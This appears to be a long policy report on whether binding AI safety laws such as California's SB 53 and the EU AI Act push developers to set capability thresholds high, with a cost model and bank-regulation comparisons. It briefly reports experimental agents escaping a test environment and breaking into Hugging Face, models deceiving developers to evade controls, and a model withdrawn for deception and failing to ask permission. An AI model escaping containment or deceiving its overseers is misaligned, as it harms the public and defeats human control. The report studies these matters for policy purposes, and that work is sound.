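# Incentives to set AI capability thresholds high once safety frameworks become legally binding

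## How voluntary safety frameworks became legal duties

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It was voluntary, so no public authority could penalise the company for departing from it. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union has imposed related duties, and New York and Illinois have adopted California's approach.

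SB 53 makes safety frameworks legally binding in that the state can penalise a developer for not following its own. But the developer, not the statute, decides how dangerous a model must be before precautions are required. Whether this gives developers a reason to set that level so high that no model will reach it soon depends partly on exactly what the laws require.

### A threshold and its safeguards

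Most frameworks divide danger into risk categories, such as biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control over the model, and set one or more capability thresholds in each. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer commits to specific safeguards. In biology, OpenAI's framework has a threshold called "High", which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI runs biology tests on its new models to judge whether they meet that description. Only if a model does is OpenAI committed to having the threshold's safeguards in place before release. These include measures that keep the model from giving users such help and tighter security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

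In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of its High threshold for biology and that it expected them to cross it soon, a passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted in its July analysis of SB 53. Three months later the company treated ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, as having reached High, and switched on the safeguards as a precaution. If OpenAI's only biology threshold had been the ability to design a new pathogen with no human help, it could have released the same product without those safeguards and still complied with its framework.

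The committee also quoted one of Google's thresholds for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it helps significantly with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level below that threshold. OpenAI's threshold concerns what a novice can do, while Google's concerns what an attacker must spend, so outsiders have no common scale for judging which is stricter.

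### From company policy to statute

After Anthropic, OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. There was no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise. An expert group advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, observed that a company which released a model without following its own safety policy "may not violate any existing laws".

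Newsom had convened that group after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to apply reasonable safeguards subject to third-party audit, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state oversight board. The expert group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53, which focused on disclosure, to put its recommendations into law. In the bill's findings, the Legislature declared that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

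On 8 July 2025, the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures and mitigations, but not their capability thresholds. The committee thought this insufficient because readers can't learn from a description of tests what result would count as dangerous. Its amendments, which Wiener accepted, required developers to publish the thresholds they used and to disclose when a model exceeded them. The committee expected this to strengthen accountability, since outside experts could test a model against the same thresholds and check the developer's report. Its analysis covered the disclosure of thresholds and left companies to decide how high to set them.

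### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which applies to two groups. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework. The others must provide a shorter report with each new model and report serious incidents.

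A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including mitigations, the use of third parties to assess risk, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The second matter on the list is defining and assessing "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute allows several tiers of thresholds but does not set a level for any of them, require that a current model be near one, or let an official reject a threshold as too high.

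The one fixed point is the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
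- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

An Attorney General could perhaps argue that a threshold set far above that definition is not a threshold for catastrophic risk, and that the developer has therefore failed to publish a compliant document. The obstacle to this argument is the word "approaches". The provision requires a description of the developer's approaches, and a developer that openly describes a high threshold has provided one. The July draft was stricter, requiring the description to be "in specific detail", a phrase missing from the enacted provision. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary from the time of the signing, says the law probably does require reasonably detailed statements about catastrophic risk, but that this would depend on implementation.

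In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the concessions Wiener had made since July to address opposition. He had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The bill was weaker in most respects, but it had become more explicit that developers must follow their own safety frameworks. The July analysis listed the developer's duties as writing, implementing and publishing a framework, and the September analysis added "comply with".

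The penalty clause now covers a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as well as failure to publish one. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The clause does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether keeping a model on the market for six months without a promised safeguard would count as one violation or many. As an illustration, one maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the bottom of the covered range, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

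Violations are also hard to detect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does require large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a breach to the Attorney General. But developers produce the assessments themselves, and they may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

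### How a developer may change its framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The framework must also describe what triggers an update.

These duties concern disclosure. A developer can change its framework without approval or advance notice, and can loosen it as freely as tighten it. SB 53 sets no standard that the justification must meet and does not define "material". It also leaves open which version applies between the company's decision to change its framework and the publication of the new text. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first, explain why, and comply with the revised document. It cannot lawfully leave the old text on its website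 and ignore it.

The drawback for a company is that it must make such a change in public and give reasons that critics, customers and legislators can read. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as the design of the law. SB 53 lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, devise their own risk management, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The law is meant to generate evidence for later policy. According to the report, the choices California still has to make include how detailed frameworks should be.

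### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act covers models trained with less compute than California's law does, and it allows larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million.

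The Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet the Act's duties, which the Act itself does not spell out. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework and following the chapter's other measures, and can then cite the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have the same duties and must show by other means that they meet them. Signatories define their own risk tiers, as developers do in California, but at least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do. The Code's rules on changing a framework are somewhat stricter than SB 53's. The developer must record how and why it changed the framework, and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

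New York's RAISE Act was at first the harshest of the American laws. The version that passed both houses in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to the Californian text and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Illinois has followed with SB 315, and Ziosi says SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in both states.

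### Dates, pre-emption and enforcement

The duties arrived in this order:

- **April 2021:** the European Commission proposes the AI Act. The EU adopts it in June 2024.
- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53, by the record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The RAISE Act follows in New York in March.
- **10 July 2025:** the EU Code of Practice appears.
- **16 July 2025:** the California Assembly committee takes up the amendments that add capability thresholds to SB 53.
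- **2 August 2025:** the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, as yet without fines.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 comes into force, and with it the penalty for not following one's framework.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.
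- **By November 2026:** Illinois has joined the states with a framework on the Californian model.
- **1 January 2027:** the RAISE Act takes effect. In California the first official reports on incidents, on whistleblowers' disclosures and on the law's definitions fall due.

Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US government has stated a goal of replacing the patchwork of state rules with a federal statute. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 California proposed further legislation, with safety and security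 standards and continuing oversight of developers, to close what it called a federal "gap".

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count, but only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft of the bill had also counted loss of control that only damaged property. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the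 hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August 2026.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public", the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53. But the complaint's caption cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and no section of SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices generally, which may leave room for an argument based on SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes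 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

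## Why enforcement can make a strict threshold costly

SB 53 lets a developer choose its own capability thresholds and penalises it for not following them. A strict threshold, one that the developer's next models may well reach, therefore exposes the developer to costs that a lenient threshold does not. The simple formula below shows when those costs are large enough to change what a company writes in its safety framework. The dollar amounts used with it are illustrative, except for the penalties set by law.

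### What a developer pays when a model reaches its threshold

Suppose a developer has published a threshold and one of its models turns out to have the capability described there. The developer can respond in three ways.

The company can do what it promised, at a cost S that includes building and running the safeguards and the revenue lost while deployment is delayed. Amazon promises in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that once a model reaches a critical threshold "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards". Such promises are common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment in 9 of 12 company frameworks. Delay can easily be the larger part of S. If a model would earn $6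 billion a year, each month of waiting costs $500 million.

The developer can break the promise and release the model anyway, which damages its reputation by an amount v. If the promise is legally enforceable, the developer also faces an expected legal loss of eL, where e is the chance of a penalty and L is its size.

Or it can revise its framework first, so that the model no longer reaches any threshold. The burden of doing so is r, which covers the work of rewriting the document and the criticism that follows.

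A developer that cares only about cost will choose the cheapest of the three. If q is the chance that one of its models reaches the threshold, the expected cost of having that threshold is:

q × min(S, v + eL, r)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three amounts in the brackets. Raising the threshold lowers q, and a threshold that no model could reach costs nothing. For the thresholds companies had in 2025, q was not small. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

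### A worked example

In this example, a threshold has an even chance of being reached (q = 0.5), safeguards and delay would cost $500 million, and breaking the promise would carry a reputational cost of $200 million. The example does not yet include revision.

Without a law, complying would cost the developer $500 million and breaking its commitment would cost $200 million, so it would break the commitment. The threshold's expected cost is half of $200 million, or $100 million.

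A 30% chance of a single $1 million fine, the most SB 53 allows for one violation, would add an expected legal loss of $300,000, bringing the cost of breaking the promise to $200.3 million. The threshold's expected cost would rise by $150,000 to $100.15 million, a difference a developer would hardly notice.

Under the EU's AI Act, the fine could instead be as high as 3% of annual turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A 30% chance of that maximum fine adds $180 million to the expected cost of breaking the promise, bringing the total to $380 million. The threshold's expected cost then rises to $190 million.

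The developer breaks its promise in all three cases, because doing so costs at most $380 million and complying costs $500 million. The larger fine nearly doubles the cost of having a strict threshold, but the safeguards still aren't installed. Complying would be cheaper only if the expected legal loss exceeded $300 million. With a $600 million fine, the chance of a penalty would have to be above 50%. With SB 53's maximum fine and a 30% chance of a penalty, the state would have to be able to prove more than 1,000 violations.

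Stronger enforcement would make developers keep the strict promises they have already published. But a company still drafting its framework can avoid the cost of a strict promise by setting a higher threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the chance of reaching it from 50% to 10%. That saves the developer $80 million with no law, $80.12 million with the Californian fine and $152 million with the European one. The developer also loses the goodwill that a strict threshold would earn from customers, staff and governments. If that goodwill is worth $100 million, the developer chooses the strict threshold with no law or under the Californian fine, but the higher one under the European fine.

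### Revising the threshold instead

SB 53 and the EU Code both let a developer change its framework, so the calculation has to include revision. At a cost of $50 million, revision is the cheapest response in every case:

| Legal situation | Cost of breaking the promise | Expected cost of the threshold without revision | Expected cost if revision costs $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | $200m | $100m | $25m |
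| 30% chance of a $1m fine | $200.3m | $100.15m | $25m |
| 30% chance of a fine of 3% of $20bn | $380m | $190m | $25m |

A higher initial threshold now saves the developer only $20 million, less than the $100 million of goodwill. The developer therefore publishes the strict threshold in all three legal situations and rewrites it if a model is about to reach it. Its incentive is now to revise the threshold late rather than set it high at the start, and someone who read only the first version of the framework would see no sign of this.

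If revision is more expensive, the law can affect which response the developer chooses. When revision costs $300 million, a developer facing no law would break its promise, since that costs $200 million. The European fine raises the cost of breaking the promise to $380 million, so the developer would revise instead. It then rewrites the promise lawfully rather than openly breaking it, but still releases the model without the promised safeguards.

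How much a company suffers from revising its safety framework is uncertain, but Anthropic's experience provides some evidence. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund reported that some people had lost trust in the company's commitments as a result. Their first reaction was "rather negative", though they became more positive after studying the document. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. If they do, revision harms the first company more than it harms those that follow.

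A developer that raises a threshold while a finished model is waiting for release has an obvious motive, so it will probably draw more criticism than if it had raised the threshold earlier. But a developer that revises early draws criticism even if no model would have reached the threshold, while one that waits needs to revise only if a model does. If there is a 50% chance that a model will reach the threshold, revising early is the better choice for the developer only if it draws less than half as much criticism as revising late.

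### When the law makes no difference

The law adds nothing to the cost of a threshold if S is below v, because the developer would install the safeguards rather than break its commitment even if there were no legal penalty. If safeguards and delay cost $150 million and the reputational cost is still $200 million, the threshold's expected cost is $75 million in all three legal situations. The law also adds nothing if r is below v, because the developer would revise anyway.

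S is most likely to be low when a company has already built the safeguards for an earlier model. This may explain why OpenAI has continued to treat its models as having reached thresholds since SB 53 came into force. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first with High capability in cybersecurity, and turned on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to keep its thresholds from taking effect would have used that uncertainty to conclude that the model had not crossed it.

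The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI and its critics dispute whether it installed every safeguard it had promised. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that these appeared to be missing at release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". If OpenAI's reading is right, reaching the threshold required fewer safeguards than outsiders had assumed, but if the Midas Project's is right, OpenAI reached the threshold and then broke part of its promise.

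Reputation alone has not been enough to make companies keep all their promises. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies were inconsistent in keeping earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The formula predicts this if securing weights costs more than watermarking, which it probably does.

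Competition can also push S above v. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker conditions for triggering safeguards, or conditions that are harder to verify, others come under pressure to match it. This is partly because delay costs a company more when its rivals don't wait. A developer whose safeguards and delay cost $150 million would comply. If its rivals' releases raised that cost to $400 million, it would break its promise, and a legal penalty would then add to the cost of its threshold.

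### How large the legal loss could be

The example's 30% chance of a penalty is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower under SB 53. Private parties can't sue over a developer's failure to follow its framework, so only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders can't inspect, so a third party would struggle to show that a model had crossed a threshold.

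A missing document is easier for outsiders to spot. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, each new model should receive a level from one to three in each of four risk categories. The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law. By September the group had accused the company of at least three breaches of SB 53 in 2026, according to Capital's Romanian news report *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

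A developer that weighed only SB 53's fines would still underestimate its legal risk. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack under laws older than SB 53, and is asking the court to issue injunctions and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, IBTimes UK reports. If a developer had a 10% chance of losing $1 billion in such a case, its expected legal loss would be $100 million, and the strict threshold in the example would cost $150 million instead of $100 million.

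But much of this risk existed before SB 53 and doesn't depend on it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly claiming to have robust monitoring and secure test environments. A company can make misleading claims in any public document, so if the state wins on this point, moving an ambitious promise out of the document that SB 53 covers will reduce a developer's legal exposure by less than the developer might expect.

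The law could also raise the reputational cost of a breach, because customers and investors may ignore a campaign group's accusation but take a court's finding seriously. If a court's finding raised that cost from $200 million to $350 million, the threshold's expected cost would be $175.15 million, nearly all of it from reputation. SB 53 might then influence what companies write in their frameworks even though its fines are trivial to them.

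### What rewards a strict threshold

The $100 million of goodwill in the example stands for several benefits, some better supported than others.

Customers sometimes reward caution, but they have more reason to reward reliable products than strict thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests of deception and of asking permission before acting. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, chief executive Sam Altman treated this as an ordinary product decision because the model would not have been good for users. A customer soon notices an agent that lies about what it has done, but may never learn how much help with a biological weapon a model must offer before its developer adds safeguards, and loses nothing directly if that threshold is high.

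Employees can read the framework and see whether the company follows it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, attributes most of the old policy's force to this. Staff knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered the goal met resistance. He thinks the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. SB 53 adds to employees' influence because, according to the National Law Review, those who suffer retaliation for reporting a breach can sue the company themselves.

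Insurers could in principle charge less to a developer with strict thresholds, but they would first have to check those thresholds, and the tests are as closed to them as to other outsiders.

Governments can threaten to set thresholds themselves if developers' frameworks are visibly lax, and California's November proposal for safety and security standards makes that threat more credible. But new rules would apply to the whole industry, while the savings from a lax threshold go only to the company that wrote it, so each company has an incentive to leave restraint to others. A common minimum, such as the one Anterola and colleagues propose, would address this directly because no company could go below it, though any could be stricter. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but there is no evidence yet that it would set minimum thresholds.

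### Pressure on the risk assessment at Anthropic

In practice, the developer's own staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold, whereas the formula assumes q depends only on the technology. The company can therefore respond in a fourth way, by concluding that the model falls short. Karnofsky has described the pressure to do this inside Anthropic.

The pressure concerned two thresholds in the old policy: CBRN-4, the next level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross both within about two years. People at the company generally understood the policy to require that Anthropic then protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps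 for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

In the formula, q was substantial and S was enormous. Karnofsky writes that declaring that a model had crossed either line could have greatly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

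Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave the same incentive as one of its reasons for the new policy. They say the company had three options if it could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind its rivals. It could invoke a clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, which would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. Williams and Freund preferred the third option, and had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

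Karnofsky was well placed to know, and his account doesn't flatter his employer. But he had pressed for the revision, and his account supports the case for it. He also describes pressure but no false result, so his account doesn't show that any developer has misjudged a model because of that pressure.

Only some of the old policy's thresholds had this effect. The ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, were demanding but achievable, and Karnofsky thinks the policy succeeded in getting much of the work on them done. The pressure on the assessments came from thresholds whose safeguards he considered out of reach. Strictness alone was therefore not the problem, and a company could relieve the pressure by promising more achievable safeguards without moving the threshold.

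This incentive arose under a policy that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily, so it does not depend on a law. Enforcement would strengthen it, because a company that admitted reaching CBRN-4 and carried on would face a penalty as well as embarrassment. SB 53 also creates an opposing incentive by penalising materially false statements about compliance. That should deter a company from hiding a clear result, but it will rarely help when the result is unclear. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after research that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. When the evidence is this inconclusive, a company could favour the conclusion that suits it without saying anything a court would find false.

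### What the two views predict

On the incentive view, legal enforcement has given developers a new reason to avoid thresholds that take effect. On the no-effect view, the laws mostly wrote existing practice into statute, and frameworks have changed for other reasons. Before SB 53 passed, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* similarly described it as requiring a few powerful companies to follow their own policies and publish documents that most of them already shared, if inconsistently. Both views allow for weaker frameworks in 2026, but they differ on when and where the weakening should happen.

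The incentive view predicts that developers will raise thresholds their next models are likely to reach, and leave alone those that are remote or whose safeguards they already have. Where thresholds are easy to revise, the changes should come shortly before a model would reach the threshold. They should also be more common among companies exposed to the EU's fines than among those that face only California's. The no-effect view predicts that thresholds will move in both directions as tests improve, that the changes will have begun before the laws, and that developers will continue to declare thresholds reached about as often as they did before 2026.

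A developer saves the most by removing a risk category from its framework when its models are close to that category's threshold and the safeguards are expensive. If the incentive view is right, those are the categories developers would remove. California's statute limits this because its definition of catastrophic risk covers certain weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A compliance framework (the document a developer designates as meeting its legal duty) that ignored one of these might break the law, so removals would mostly affect harms outside the definition. If the laws had no effect, companies would drop the categories they have come to consider less dangerous, including some with inexpensive safeguards, and would also drop them from their voluntary policies.

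A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or excuses it from stricter ones, because of what rivals do. The developer avoids the cost of the safeguards without breaching its framework. If the incentive view is right, these clauses should spread once a breach carries a legal penalty, appear in compliance frameworks, and let the developer judge whether rivals' actions trigger them. But even a purely voluntary policy costs more to follow when rivals don't wait. If the no-effect view is right, the clauses should therefore predate the laws and become more common as competition intensifies, whether or not the framework is enforceable.

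Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, which lowers the chance of a penalty. A developer responding to this incentive would replace "will" with "may", add words such as "appropriate", and move its ambitious promises from the compliance framework to a voluntary policy. The clearest sign would be a company making a firm promise in its voluntary policy and a weaker version of the same promise in its compliance framework. If the laws had little effect, the two documents should be about equally firm, and any vagueness in the newer frameworks should already be present in those written before 2026.

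## Evidence from industries that write the standards they are held to

California has enforced safety frameworks for about a year, which is too short to show how developers respond to the threat of a penalty. Banks, food processors and chemical plants have been regulated for much longer under laws that rely partly on their own measures or plans. Banks skewed their measures in their own favour, while plants that had to write pollution plans seem to have become somewhat cleaner. Much of this difference comes from what a strict standard costs the firm that writes it and how easily someone else can check it.

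### The theory of regulation through firms' own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of emissions. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify its hazards, plan its own ways of controlling them and monitor whether they work. SB 53 is mostly management-based, since developers must write and follow a safety framework but choose their own capability thresholds.

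Food safety is the closest parallel in the article. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to find the points in production where they can remove or reduce a hazard, and to set a limit at each one, such as a minimum temperature for cooking chicken. The company chooses each limit, checks that production stays within it, and writes down in advance what it will do if production doesn't. It can start using this plan without getting it approved.

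A lenient limit in its own safety plan protects a food company much less than a lenient threshold protects an AI developer. Inspectors can read the company's plan and records, take samples and make their own measurements. The company can also violate the law by shipping contaminated food, even if the food met the limits in its plan. SB 53 has no such rule for a dangerous model that the developer's framework permits.

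Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in letting firms write their own plans. Firms know more than regulators about their own risks, they are more likely to follow rules they consider reasonable, and they can experiment. They conclude that the approach can work well when firms differ greatly from one another and regulators have difficulty monitoring results. Both conditions hold for AI developers. But regulators who can't easily monitor results also can't easily spot a lenient plan, and bank regulators ran into this problem.

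### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel I agreement of 1988, an ordinary loan to a company required the same capital whether the company was sound or close to failure. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and required less capital when that estimate was lower.

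*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined how German banks used this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new method. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so these banks moved their loans to the new method in stages, over up to five years. During that time, two banks could lend to the same company when only one of them would save capital by reporting a low risk. Both had to estimate the same risk, because the estimate concerned the borrower and not the terms of the loan.

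Banks reported a risk of default 22% to 29% lower when the estimate affected their capital requirement. For a typical loan, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the risk was greater than they reported.

The gap between estimates and actual defaults was widest where a low estimate saved the most capital. The Basel formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an estimate that is already low frees up the most money. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four groups of equal size:

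| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimate | Capital required using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, about 76% more than the rules required. The data run from 2008 to 2012, so unexpected defaults during the financial crisis could account for some of this shortfall. They could not explain why two banks estimated different default risks for the same company in the same year, depending on whether the estimate affected their capital requirements.

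A more innocent explanation is that companies tend to borrow from whichever bank's model rates them most favourably. New loans would then have risk estimates that are too low, even if nobody at the bank intended it. Behn and colleagues can't exclude this, though they think the higher interest rates count against it. They also stress that their findings are not about outright fraud.

For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated 2010 default rates by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. The banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new method. Supervisors would have noticed such a cut. They had also approved the models, so the bias probably entered through judgements that feed into the models, such as how well a borrower is managed.

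### Banks under pressure

If banks understate risk so they can hold less capital, those with the least capital should understate it most. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested this in the United States by comparing the risk estimates that 15 banks gave for loans they shared, using data on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, the most optimistic bank reported a risk 25% below the median for the same loan, and the most cautious reported one 69% above it.

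When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate of a borrower's chance of default was about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to other banks. A bank that tolerates more risk might both hold less capital and judge borrowers more generously, so Plosser and Santos repeated the test within each bank over time. The link remained, though it was weaker for loans to publicly traded companies, about which outsiders have more information. Some of the banks were still testing their models before using them to set capital requirements, so part of the incentive lay in the future.

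*The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines trading rather than lending. A bank estimates the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and regulators use the estimate to set its capital requirement. They also count the days when the bank's losses exceed the estimate. If its estimates are accurate, a bank should have about 0.63 such days a quarter. The sample of 16 large American, European and Canadian banks, with 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013, averaged 0.54. But the average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 between 2007 and 2009.

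When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, its trading losses exceeded its own reported risk estimate on 1.17 more days in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the sample average. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once. Another possible explanation is that some banks lost capital in the financial crisis and also had models that performed badly in it, without deliberately understating their risk.

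Begley and colleagues addressed this using a rule that increases regulators' scrutiny of a bank, and lets them raise its capital requirement, once its losses have exceeded its estimate five times in a year. Banks just past that line exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just short of it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly between the fourth time and the fifth, but after the fifth the bank has less reason to avoid another because it already faces many of the consequences of extra scrutiny.

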